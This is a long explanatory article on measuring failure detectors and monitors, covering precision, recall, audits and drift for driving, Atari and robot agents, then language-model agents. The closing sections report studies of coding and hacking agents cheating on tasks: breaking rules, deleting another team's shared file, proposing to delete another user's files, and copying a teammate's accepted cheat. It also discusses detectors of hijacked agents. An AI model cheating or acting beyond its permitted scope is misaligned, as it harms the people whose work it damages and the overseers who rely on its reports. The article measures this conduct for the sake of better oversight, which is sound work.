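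Published tests often contain a far higher share of failures than real use would produce. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 evaluations of detectors that look for signs of an attacker having taken over a language-model agent. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. In the paper's own experiments, one detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every attack it caught.

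Precision also depends on which safe cases are in the test. The same detector raised an alarm on 12% of ordinary sessions and 39% of the benchmark's hard but harmless sessions. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% when the harmless sessions were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard. A blind-spot classifier tested mainly on empty roads would similarly look better than it is.

### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

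A ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate. The classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate appears near the top left corner, where a perfect classifier would be. Its position is the same whether failures make up half of the cases or 0.5%, because recall is calculated only from failures and the false-alarm rate only from non-failures. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, so the same classifier drops from 95% to 8.3% precision when failures fall from half of the cases to 0.5%.

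Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, used simulated data to show that precision can fall while the ROC curve stays the same. One point on the curve represented 500 true and 160 false alarms when the classes were the same size, and 500 true and 1,600 false alarms when there were ten negatives for each positive. Precision at that point fell from about 76% to 24%.

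Saito and Rehmsmeier also compared five programs that search for microRNA genes, using 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates. The program with the largest area under the ROC curve, 0.886, had an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.054. Another program had a smaller ROC area, 0.772, but nearly twice the precision-recall area, 0.106. They recommend precision-recall plots for data with such unequal classes.

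Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that the ROC curve isn't misleading, because anyone who knows the base rate can calculate precision from it. They consider its independence from the base rate an advantage. If a developer tests one classifier in a city with many ambulances and another in a city with few, the difference in base rates alone will make the areas under their precision-recall curves differ.

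Richardson and colleagues show in simulations that dividing the precision-recall area by the base rate doesn't solve this. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which tests detectors of faulty tool calls, nevertheless uses this adjustment to compare language models. Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring the ROC area only where the false-alarm rate is low, for example up to 10%. The limit would have to be much lower for the driving example, where a 10% rate means 9,950 false alarms.

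*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that correcting a single ranking mistake between two cases ranked next to each other raises the area under the ROC curve by the same amount wherever the mistake occurs, but raises the area under the precision-recall curve more if the mistake is among the highest scores.

Suppose a classifier ranks ten actions from most to least risky, and the two failures are in second and tenth place. The ROC area is 0.44. Moving either failure up one place raises it to 0.50. The precision-recall area, calculated by averaging the precision at each failure, starts at 0.35. It rises to 0.60 if the failure in second place moves up one place, but only to 0.36 if the one in tenth place does.

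McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area when missed failures are the main concern, because the failures most likely to be missed have low scores. They prefer the precision-recall area when false alarms are much worse than misses. They also warn that choosing models by precision-recall area can favour groups in which positives are common. A developer who did this might get better at detecting a frequent failure while neglecting a rarer one.

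A literature search found 424 papers claiming that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better measure when classes are unequal in size, and 167 of them cited nothing for the claim. Some of the others cited work that recommended looking at the curve, which is different from using the area under it to choose a model.

Neither area tells an overseer how many false alarms to expect, as *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) points out for cancer detection. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, recommend reporting the ROC area with a calibration plot and a measure of practical value such as net benefit:

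net benefit = [failures caught − false alarms × t / (1 − t)] / number of cases,

where t is the probability threshold for an alarm. If a failure is as bad as 200 questions and the helper is perfect, t is 0.5%, so 199 false alarms cancel out one caught failure. The table compares the new classifier with the earlier one that raised an alarm for every large white vehicle.

| | Large-white-vehicle classifier | New classifier |
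|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 400 | 450 |
| False alarms | 1,600 | 4,975 |
| Precision | 20% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Net benefit per 100,000 actions | 392 | 425 |

The new classifier is more useful at these costs, even though its precision and F1 are less than half the old one's. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures on two criteria: whether the correct probabilities give the best expected score, and whether the measure clearly reflects either statistical accuracy or the value of decisions. Only F1 failed both. But the new classifier's advantage depends on a reliable helper. If the helper errs 1% of the time, the new classifier's extra questions cancel out that advantage, and its total cost is 26,275, compared with 26,000 for the old one.

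The ROC area is useful for comparing candidate classifiers. To decide whether to use one, the developer needs to know its recall, precision and number of alarms at the chosen threshold and expected base rate.

### How little a small test proves

If a test contains 20 failures and the classifier catches 18, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. A classifier with a true recall of 68% would still catch at least 18 of the 20 about one time in 40.

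Catching 180 out of 200 would narrow the interval to about 85% to 94%, but finding 200 failures would take about 40,000 random labels.

These intervals assume that the failures are independent, so the developer should count encounters rather than camera frames. With seven encounters in the test set, catching all seven shows only that recall is probably above 59%. Abbasi and colleagues similarly calculate intervals for recorded agent runs by resampling whole groups of runs that share a user task.

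The false-alarm rate is easier to measure because safe actions are plentiful. Even so, 50 false alarms in 1,000 independent safe actions are compatible with a rate from 3.7% to 6.5%. At 90% recall, precision would then be between about 6.5% and 11%.

### Auditing the cases without an alarm

An overseer who checks every alarm learns how many are real. The missed failures are among the 94,575 actions without an alarm, which nobody has checked. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, study the same problem in systems that choose which documents people will review. They prove that labels from the selected cases alone cannot give a useful bound on the number missed, so someone also has to label a sample of the cases that were not selected.

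If the developer audits 1,000 random actions that raised no alarm and finds none unacceptable, the failure rate among all such actions could still be as high as 0.3% by the 3/n rule. That would mean about 284 missed failures, so with 450 caught, recall could be as low as 61%. A classifier that misses only 50 failures has a 59% chance of producing a clean audit of this size.

To work out how large the audit should be, the developer can start from the recall they want to establish. *SemReuse* (2026), which describes a system for answering database queries, gives the number of misses allowed for a recall of at least t when the classifier has caught G failures:

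G(1 − t) / t.

A classifier that catches 450 failures has at least 90% recall if it misses no more than 50. Ruling out more than 50 misses takes about 5,700 labels on unflagged cases, with no failures among them. Showing 95% recall takes about 12,000. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no audit method can do much better, because the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of unflagged cases divided by the number of misses to rule out.

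Only a classifier with recall well above 90% is likely to pass such an audit, because if it misses 50 failures, 5,700 labels will include three of them on average. The developer also has to finalize the classifier and its threshold before looking at the audit labels. If they lower the threshold in response to a missed failure, they need a new sample to test the new threshold.

A stratified audit makes better use of the labels by sampling some groups of cases more heavily and weighting the results, as in the earlier screening example. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes grouping comments by classifier score and sampling them this way to estimate how many rule-breaking comments a platform misses.

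Suppose 4,575 of the unflagged actions have scores just below the threshold and contain 40 of the 50 missed failures. The other 90,000 contain ten. A standard rule called Neyman allocation, which *AB/BA analysis* (2022) applies to speech recognition, makes the number of labels in each group proportional to

N√(p(1 − p)),

where N is the size of the group and p is its expected failure rate. With a budget of 1,000 labels, about 310 go to the small group. The typical error in the estimated number of misses falls from 69 to 43.

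However, a clean result from this audit would guarantee less, because with 690 labels from the large group there could still be about 391 missed failures there, more than the 284 possible after a clean simple random audit. Stratification gives a better estimate of the number of misses when the developer already has a good idea where they are, but a simple random sample puts a tighter limit on how many there could be if that idea is wrong.

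### Mistakes in the test labels

The examples so far have assumed that the test labels are correct. The overseer in an earlier example caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 1% of safe actions, which produced 450 true failure labels and 995 false ones. If the developer tests the new classifier on these labels, and the classifier's errors are unrelated to the overseer's, it raises an alarm on 405 of the actions with true labels and about 50 of those with false labels. Its measured recall is 455 out of 1,445, or 31%, although its real recall is 90%.

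The measured precision is 8.4%, almost the same as the true value. This is a coincidence that arises because, among the alarms, the overseer labeled 50 non-failures as failures and missed 45 real failures, so the two errors nearly cancel.

A careful second check of the 1,445 failure labels would remove the false ones and bring the measured recall back to 90%. Measured precision would then be 7.5%, slightly below the true value, because the 45 missed failures would still count as false alarms.

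Errors that the classifier shares with the overseer make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose a safety driver fails to notice 50 failures at night, and a classifier trained on that driver's labels misses the same 50. If the driver also labels the test data and the classifier misses nothing else, measured recall will be 100%. The test labels should therefore come from someone else, preferably someone who can replay the recording slowly and use sensor data that the driver did not have. That person shouldn't know which actions raised an alarm.

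Audits are especially sensitive to false failure labels. An auditor who wrongly flags 1% of safe actions will report about ten failures in a sample of 1,000, which scales up to 946 apparent misses when the true number is 50. Rechecking every reported failure takes little work because there are so few. Overlooked failures matter less. If the auditor catches only 90% of failures, the upper limit on misses after an audit that finds no failures rises from 284 to 315.

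### What changes after deployment

Precision changes with the base rate. If the car moves to a city where failures are five times as common, the classifier's precision rises from 8.3% to 32%. In a city where they are a fifth as common, it falls to 1.8%. These figures assume that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, which is unlikely if the new city has different vehicles and roads.

Abbasi and colleagues tested what happens when an agent starts using unfamiliar tools. They hid more and more tool names from detectors that had learned to use those names. With every name hidden, one detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. That detector had an input for "unknown tool" that had never appeared in training. When the researchers hid some names at random during training, the rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

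Training of this kind doesn't prevent every problem. Another detector had no untrained inputs, but on kinds of work it had not seen, its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6% in one case and its recall fell from 80% to 35% in another. The researchers also adjusted the thresholds of two detectors without new labels, by matching each one's previous alarm rate. One still had a false-alarm rate of 22% to 31%, and the other's recall dropped to between 12% and 27%.

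A new policy can make the classifier out of date even if the roads stay the same, because the overseers labelled what the old policy did. Suppose an update teaches the car to respond correctly around large white vehicles. The classifier will still raise 2,000 alarms there, all now false. If the update also makes the car worse at junctions, the classifier's training data will have no examples of those failures.

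The developer can reuse some of the old labels by running the new policy on recorded observations. Where it chooses the same action in the same state, the old judgement still applies. If 3% of the actions change, the overseer has to judge 3,000 actions instead of all 100,000. The new policy also needs some supervised driving, because it may take the car into situations that the recordings don't contain.

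Alarms also leave gaps in the evidence, because when the agent hands over control, nobody sees whether it would have failed. If a helper handles every large white vehicle successfully, the records will show no failures around them. A developer who retrained the classifier on those outcomes would teach it that large white vehicles are safe, and the failures would return.

To avoid this, the system should record the action the agent intended to take at each alarm, and the overseer should judge it. The judgment shows whether that action was acceptable, but not what the agent would have done next. Where mistakes are harmless, the developer can also let the agent continue after a small random share of alarms and give those cases more weight. That would be too dangerous with a real ambulance.

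### A classifier overseeing an agent that keeps learning

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested a classifier on agents that changed throughout the experiment. The aim was for an agent to learn an Atari game without ever causing a catastrophe, meaning an action the overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances.

For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one before it took effect, and the agent received a penalty each time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on the person's decisions and set its threshold low to try to avoid any misses. For the next 12 to 24 hours, the classifier blocked actions in the person's place while the game ran at normal speed and the agent kept learning.

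The catastrophes were artificial, and a person could prevent each one at the last moment. In Pong, the agent's paddle was not allowed near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent was not allowed to shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was not allowed to lose a life on the first level. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

The classifier prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. Without retraining, the Pong classifier also worked on several other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden area. A classifier can remain reliable when the agent changes, at least when the rule depends on something as simple as the position of a paddle.

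Saunders and colleagues counted the catastrophic actions that the trained Pong agent attempted, to see whether it still needed the classifier. Even after mastering the game, the agent attempted about one per 100 episodes. With learning switched off, the rate fell to 0.3 per 100 episodes, and to zero if the agent also always chose its most probable action. They conclude that the agent kept forgetting the penalty as it learned. Good behaviour during a test is therefore weak evidence that an agent will behave well if it continues to learn.

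In Road Runner, the first classifier kept deaths rare early in training, but after 16 million frames they became almost as common as without oversight, because the agent had learned to reach situations that the classifier misjudged. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and trained the classifier again. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, which is 50 times lower than the 0.005 without oversight but still one death in every 10,000 frames.

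Saunders and colleagues checked the classifier on held-out data from the period of human oversight. That period covered only the agent's first few hours of play, so the check did not test how the classifier would handle behaviour the agent learned much later. They suggest returning to human oversight whenever the agent's behaviour starts to change.

That could take a great deal of human time. They estimate it as

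time per judgement × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

In Pong, a human took 0.8 seconds to check each observation, and the agent at first attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent would have to explore many rooms to find all the ledges it could fall from, the estimated time is at least a year. Each new test therefore takes longer as the agent improves.

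*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the single classifier with an ensemble of four and averaged their predictions. It also added a learned model of the environment, which the system uses to simulate the agent's policy up to ten steps ahead before the agent acts. If the predicted risk is too high at any step, the system blocks the action. This can prevent accidents that a last-moment correction cannot, such as a collision when a fast-moving object needs several steps to brake.

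In five simulated control tasks, their system reduced the number of catastrophes and almost eliminated them in the simplest environment. They compared it with a version of Saunders and colleagues' method that had the same four classifiers, so the ensemble doesn't explain the improvement. Looking ahead probably explains much of it, although the new system also used different penalties and explored differently.

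Human oversight took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for the harder ones. Xu and colleagues kept this time short by sometimes starting the agent near an obstacle and by withholding the penalty for collisions, so that it didn't quickly learn to avoid them. The dangers were fixed obstacles or boundaries that a person could judge in about 0.1 seconds. The experiments do not show whether an ensemble would do better when an agent encounters unfamiliar situations that every classifier misjudges.

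### A retesting routine

A developer can combine these methods into a routine:

1. Before release, fix the classifier and threshold and test them on whole drives that played no part in training. Report recall with its confidence interval, precision at the expected base rate, and separate false-alarm rates for ordinary and difficult scenes.
2. Before relying on the alarms in a new city, label a sample of local driving. Abbasi and colleagues give security teams the same advice about checking thresholds on their own data.
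3. During use, record each observation, the risk score, the agent's intended action and who was in control. Have the overseer judge the intended action at every alarm, and have someone else audit a random sample of the actions without one.
4. Monitor the alarm rate, which requires no labels. In the running example, 10,000 actions should produce about 540 alarms, so 800 would be a reason to investigate. A steady rate doesn't prove that the classifier is still catching failures.
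5. After every policy update, judge the actions that have changed and supervise some new drives. Do the same after a change of sensors or a serious missed failure.
6. If the agent learns continuously, release it in fixed versions so that each test applies to a known policy.

The audit budget limits how often the developer can update the policy. In the running example, with 1,000 audit labels a week, it takes about six weeks to establish 90% recall if the audits find no missed failures. If the policy changes every two weeks, the developer will never collect enough labels on one version, unless most of the policy's actions stay the same and their old labels can carry over.

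## Robots: training on failures or only on successes

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", into motor commands. According to *SAFE*, these policies succeed in 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% at new ones. Developers usually have many recorded successes, because the policies learn from human demonstrations, but few recorded failures. They can train a classifier on both successes and failures, or they can model the successes alone and flag new runs that depart from them.

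### The case for training on failures

A general-purpose robot constantly meets new objects and tasks, and only recorded failures show which differences from training matter. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a simulated robot had to close boxes whose sizes differed from those in training, and it succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors measured how far the robot's observations were from those in earlier successful runs, and all three raised false alarms in every run in which the robot closed the box.

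The classifier in *SAFE* takes as input the values in the policy's last layer just before the policy produces an action. The developer labels each run only as a success or a failure, and every step of a failed run counts as a failure. The classifier has one or two layers, trains in under a minute and adds less than a millisecond to each step.

In the main simulated benchmark, three policies each attempted ten tasks 50 times and failed in 15% to 46% of runs. The researchers held back three tasks for testing, so each classifier learned from roughly 30 to 100 failures. On a real robot arm, they collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, 390 failures in all, and again held back three tasks.

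The researchers also tested scores that need no examples of failure, such as how much the policy's proposed actions vary when it generates several for the same observation. The table gives the AUROC on tasks that were not in the classifier's training data.

| Policy and setting | *SAFE* (simpler version) | Best score that needs no failures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| π0-FAST, simulated | 0.80 | 0.85 |
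| π0, simulated | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| π0 variant, second simulator | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.64 | 0.54 |

The right-hand column shows the best of several scores in each row, which tilts the comparison in its favour. The classifier was still clearly ahead in three of the five settings, and slightly behind in the other two. Results varied widely depending on which tasks the researchers held back, with standard deviations of about 3 to 16 percentage points.

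On the real robot, the classifier's AUROC was 0.87 on familiar tasks, but much of what it had learned did not carry over to new ones. In one of the simulated settings, failing runs from different tasks had similar internal features. The researchers found no such clear grouping on the real robot, perhaps because its tasks were more varied.

The main simulator stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last until the time limit. A detector that only counted elapsed time would therefore get a perfect score. To rule out this shortcut, the researchers compared all runs of a task at the same moment.

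To measure warning time, people watched the failed runs and marked when they would have taken over. The classifier often raised an alarm before that point. With one simulated policy, it predicted 40% of the failures after the first time step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the classifier was probably responding to a difficult task or starting position rather than to a mistake. The warning is still useful because the robot can ask for help before it starts.

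### Labelling the steps before a failure

If every step of a failed run counts as a failure, many training examples show a robot that has already failed, for instance by dropping a cup. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, argue that this teaches a classifier to recognize runs that have already failed rather than runs that are about to fail. For training, they used only the part of each failed run before the failure.

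They used 228 simulated tasks and eight real ones, and have released 3,180 annotated runs. On unseen tasks, their classifier improved a measure of early detection by up to 30% over the strongest learned alternative. It also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp, which can help the robot choose how to recover. However, someone has to do the extra work of marking the time and type of every failure.

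Other work from 2026 also supports the idea that a policy's internal features contain early signs of failure. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) breaks down the internal activity of one policy into simpler features and uses them to predict failures before the robot reaches a state it cannot recover from. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on the classifier in *SAFE* and aims to keep it reliable when conditions differ from those in training.

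### The case for using only successes

Collecting failures can damage the robot or hurt someone, and a classifier may not recognise kinds of failure missing from its training data. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows how varied failures can be even on a simple task. A robot putting a square on a peg sometimes never picked it up, dropped it early or late, or left it tilted on the peg. The paper also cites a project that needed about 2,000 runs to collect failures for a classifier.

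Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, present a method called FIPER that needs only 10 to 50 successful runs. It assumes that a policy about to fail both sees something unfamiliar and becomes unsure what to do. It works as follows:

1. **Score unfamiliar observations.** FIPER uses two neural networks. One has random, fixed weights, and the other learns to reproduce its output on observations from successful runs. The two networks give similar outputs for familiar observations and tend to disagree on new ones, so the distance between their outputs is the score.
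2. **Score uncertain actions.** The policy generates a batch of possible movement plans, 32 in some of the tests. For each future time step, FIPER divides space into cells and calculates the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of plans that put the robot's hand in a given cell. It adds up the entropies over all the time steps.
3. **Add up recent scores.** FIPER sums each score over a sliding window, so that one odd camera image does not trigger an alarm.
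4. **Compare with the limits.** FIPER raises an alarm only if both sums are above limits calculated from successful runs.

Entropy distinguishes real uncertainty from a choice between good options. If half of the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right, the two groups are far apart but occupy only two cells, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the plans are spread evenly over 16 cells, the entropy is 4 bits.

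### How successful runs set the limit

Most of these methods set their limits by conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to control how often a new case of the same kind will exceed a threshold. In its simplest form, the developer records the highest score in each of M successful runs and chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate δ. The threshold is the kth smallest of those M scores, where

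k = (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

Suppose δ is 10% and we have the highest score from each of 19 successful runs, the top three being 7.1, 7.8 and 9.4. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of these scores, 7.8. If a new run succeeds under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among the 20 scores. It exceeds 7.8 only if it ranks in the top two, which happens 10% of the time.

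This 10% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the developer might have recorded. The true false-alarm rate for any one set can be higher, and has about an 8% chance of being above 20%.

The number of runs also limits how low δ can be. With ten successful runs, the lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%. A lower δ would make k 11, but there are only ten scores. Guaranteeing a rate of 0.5% takes at least 199 successful runs.

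The calculation uses no failures, so it can't estimate how many the detector will miss. A threshold of 7.8 catches nearly all failures if they typically score 12 and misses nearly all of them if they typically score 3, and the guarantee about false alarms holds in both cases. If failures and successes have the same distribution of scores, the detector catches 10% of failures, no more than it would by raising alarms at random.

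A guarantee about missed failures therefore needs recorded failures. Podolinsky and colleagues use them to look for a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate under a set maximum and catches at least a set share of failures in time. To show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 90% of failures, it must be tested on at least 29 independent failures, and 29 is enough only if it catches them all.

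Both kinds of guarantee can fail in new conditions. When Podolinsky and colleagues tested on unseen tasks, certified thresholds met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of trials, compared with 0% to 21% for other methods.

### One warning sign or two

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones (shaping a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). They compared it with versions that used only one of the two scores or raised an alarm when either was too high. In the table, "constant" is the conformal threshold described above, and "band" is a conformal threshold that changes during a run. "Per step" sets a separate limit at each time step, with no guarantee for the whole run.

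| Alarm when | Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Average time of alarm, as share of maximum run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations are unfamiliar | Constant | 89% | 55% | 18% |
| Actions are uncertain | Per step | 92% | 44% | 25% |
| Both | Per step | 92% | 35% | 30% |
| Both | Band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either | Per step | 100% | 95% | 2% |

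Among the versions that caught 92% or 93% of failures, the one that required both signs had the fewest false alarms, although its warnings came somewhat later. Römer and colleagues suggest using the either-score rule when a failure could injure someone.

These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the window length and threshold type that worked best across the same five tasks. The best version of FIPER uses the per-step threshold, so the conformal guarantee does not apply to it. With the conformal band, the false-alarm rate was 16%, although the researchers had set δ between 1% and 10%. They attribute the difference to testing under altered conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

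*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite rule for large vision-language-action models. It raises an alarm when either of two scores is too high. One score measures how unusual the policy's internal features are, and the other how much each new movement plan contradicts the previous one. The two scores worked well on different real tasks, so requiring both would have missed failures that only one could detect. The best rule therefore depends on whether failures usually show both signs or only one.

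### Confident failures and new surroundings

Sentinel, a system described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, also measures whether successive plans contradict each other. It generates a batch of plans at each step, compares the overlapping parts of successive batches, and adds up the differences over the run to get a score. This detects erratic behaviour quickly, but a robot can also fail while its plans stay consistent, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. In tests designed to produce such failures, the score detected only 44% of them.

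Sentinel therefore adds a second monitor, a general-purpose vision-language model that uses video to assess whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two monitors detected 93% of the consistent failures, but the false-alarm rate rose by seven percentage points. In a real-world test with ten successful and ten failed attempts to push a chair, they detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm. With so few runs, the true recall could be as low as 69% and the true false-alarm rate as high as 45%.

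Xu and colleagues compared nine scores in FAIL-Detect, a framework that also learns only from successes. Their best score comes from a model that learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a known distribution. A new observation counts as unfamiliar if the model turns it into very unlikely noise. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of successes without an alarm, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Those averages use whichever score did best in each test, so a developer who had to choose one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

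On the real robots, too, thresholds set in familiar conditions could transfer badly to altered ones. In one task, the robot had to fold a red towel, which in the altered version started out crumpled with a blue spatula beside it. In another, it had to clean up a spill with a green towel instead of a white or grey one. Some detectors flagged nearly every successful run in the altered conditions. Setting a new threshold for each situation helped, but required successful runs from that situation. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

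### What the results mean when failures are rare

Half of the real-robot runs in *SAFE* were failures, and in the FIPER tests the share ranged from about a third to two-thirds, depending on the task. The table shows what the same error rates would mean if only 0.5% of runs failed. The false-alarm rates for *SAFE* are estimates at 90% recall, calculated from the AUROC by assuming that the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width.

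| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision if half of runs fail | Precision if 0.5% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, real robot, familiar tasks | 90% | 38% | 70% | 1.2% |
| *SAFE*, real robot, new tasks | 90% | 78% | 54% | 0.6% |
| FIPER, per-step threshold | 92% | 35% | 72% | 1.3% |
| FIPER, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 82% | 2.2% |
| Sentinel, real chair | 100% | 10% | 91% | 4.8% |

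The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the robots and tasks were different. False-alarm rates might also be lower in everyday use, since many of these tests used altered conditions to provoke failures. But none of these detectors comes close to a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%, the level at which half of the alarms would be real.

In 100,000 runs with 500 failures, FIPER would catch 460 of the failures and raise about 34,800 false alarms. If a person resolved every alarm correctly, using FIPER would be worthwhile only if a failure were at least as bad as 77 interruptions. If the person mishandled 1% of the alarms, those mistakes would cause about 353 new failures, and a failure would have to be at least as bad as about 330 interruptions.

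Current policies fail much more often than this on new tasks. If 40% of runs fail, about 64% of FIPER's alarms are real. Today's detectors can therefore be useful for unreliable robots, but as the robots improve, most alarms will be false unless the detectors' false-alarm rates also fall.

### Which approach could detect the ambulance

In the ambulance example, the policy gets the same familiar observation as it does for a delivery van, so neither its observations nor its plans are unusual. FIPER would not raise an alarm, and neither would any other method that learns only from successes and uses only what the policy observes and does.

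Such methods can still detect a hidden cause once its effects become visible. In the pretzel task, Römer and colleagues sometimes twisted the rope along its length, which changed how it bent but didn't show in the first images. The twist caused two of the ten failures, and FIPER detected all ten. The rope sprang back after the robot put it down, which the policy could observe. But a car that ignores an ambulance may already be in its way by the time the effects are visible.

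Sentinel's vision-language model might recognise an ambulance, because it has learned about the world from other data. But its task is to judge progress, and a car that keeps driving towards its destination is making progress. The model used in these tests, GPT-4o, also took 14 seconds on average to respond. A newer, faster model told to look for emergency vehicles could do better, provided the developer had thought of them beforehand.

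A classifier whose training data include ambulance failures can learn to raise an alarm around large white vehicles, even if it can't tell ambulances from vans. A large policy's internal features may contain information that doesn't show in its actions. Many of these policies build on models trained on internet images, which probably include ambulances. If the features still distinguish ambulances from vans, a classifier could learn to pick out the ambulances themselves. None of the experiments above tested this, and the failures described in *SAFE* were mostly missed grasps, dropped objects, and robots that froze or moved erratically.

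A developer with few failures can start with an alarm trained on successes and add a classifier as failures accumulate. The developer has to find some of those failures through an overseer's corrections or random checks, because the alarm would miss cases like the ambulances.

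## Applying the method to language-model agents

A language-model agent reads a request, writes a command or a message, reads the result and repeats this until the task is finished. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run commands on a user's computer, and other agents browse websites or send email. Any of them can delete files, publish private data or interfere with other people's work. Most of the method applies to them, but the labels come from different sources, and these agents can often look up a fact that a car's sensors would miss.

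### The transcript as the observation

The observation is the transcript, which contains the user's messages, the agent's earlier text and commands, and the results of those commands. The state also includes whatever the agent has not inspected, such as unopened files, the owner of a shared folder, and anything the user had in mind but didn't write down. The action is the next command or message. The overseer can be a user who approves or refuses the action, an expert who reviews it, or another model.

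Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old results. The agent lists the project's folders, finds one called "results-2025" and proposes a command to delete it. In one project, a script can recreate every file in that folder within a minute. In another, the folder holds a colleague's only copy of measurements that took months to collect. The agent observes the same transcript in both projects, so it proposes the same command, and that observation is a blind spot.

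If the folder is irreplaceable in 2% of such projects, p(o) is 2%. That is above the 1.5% threshold from the earlier cost example, so the agent should ask. But it can first check whether the files have a backup. Suppose 80% of the projects have one, and all the irreplaceable folders are in the other 20%. The risk is then zero for projects with a backup and 10% for those without, so the agent needs to ask only a fifth as often.

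Claude Code has a similar check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier that reviews the agent's actions now sees a list of unsaved changes before the agent runs a command that could discard them.

Inspecting files doesn't reveal what the user meant, though. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers, without specifying whose files. The agent proposed deleting another user's files, and an automatic checker approved the command. When the researchers added that only the user's own files could be deleted, the checker blocked the same command.

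### How often these agents fail

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. It was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes crossing boundaries as well as fooling the scoring system. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

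If a classifier had 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, 13% of its alarms would be correct for GPT-6.2 Astra and 97% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average cheating rate is also a poor guide to any one task. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that the agent cheated in 20% of the runs in one scenario and never in the others.

The rate also depends on the kind of task. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in tests of hacking skill, and counted leaving the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule as cheating. The five models attempted to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to 茄子 (2026) in *最新安全评估报告*.

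These figures may not match the rates in everyday use, because test designers choose situations that tempt agents to misbehave, and most real requests don't. An agent's behavior can also depend on what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A developer who tested each agent separately would badly underestimate how often they cheat in a team.

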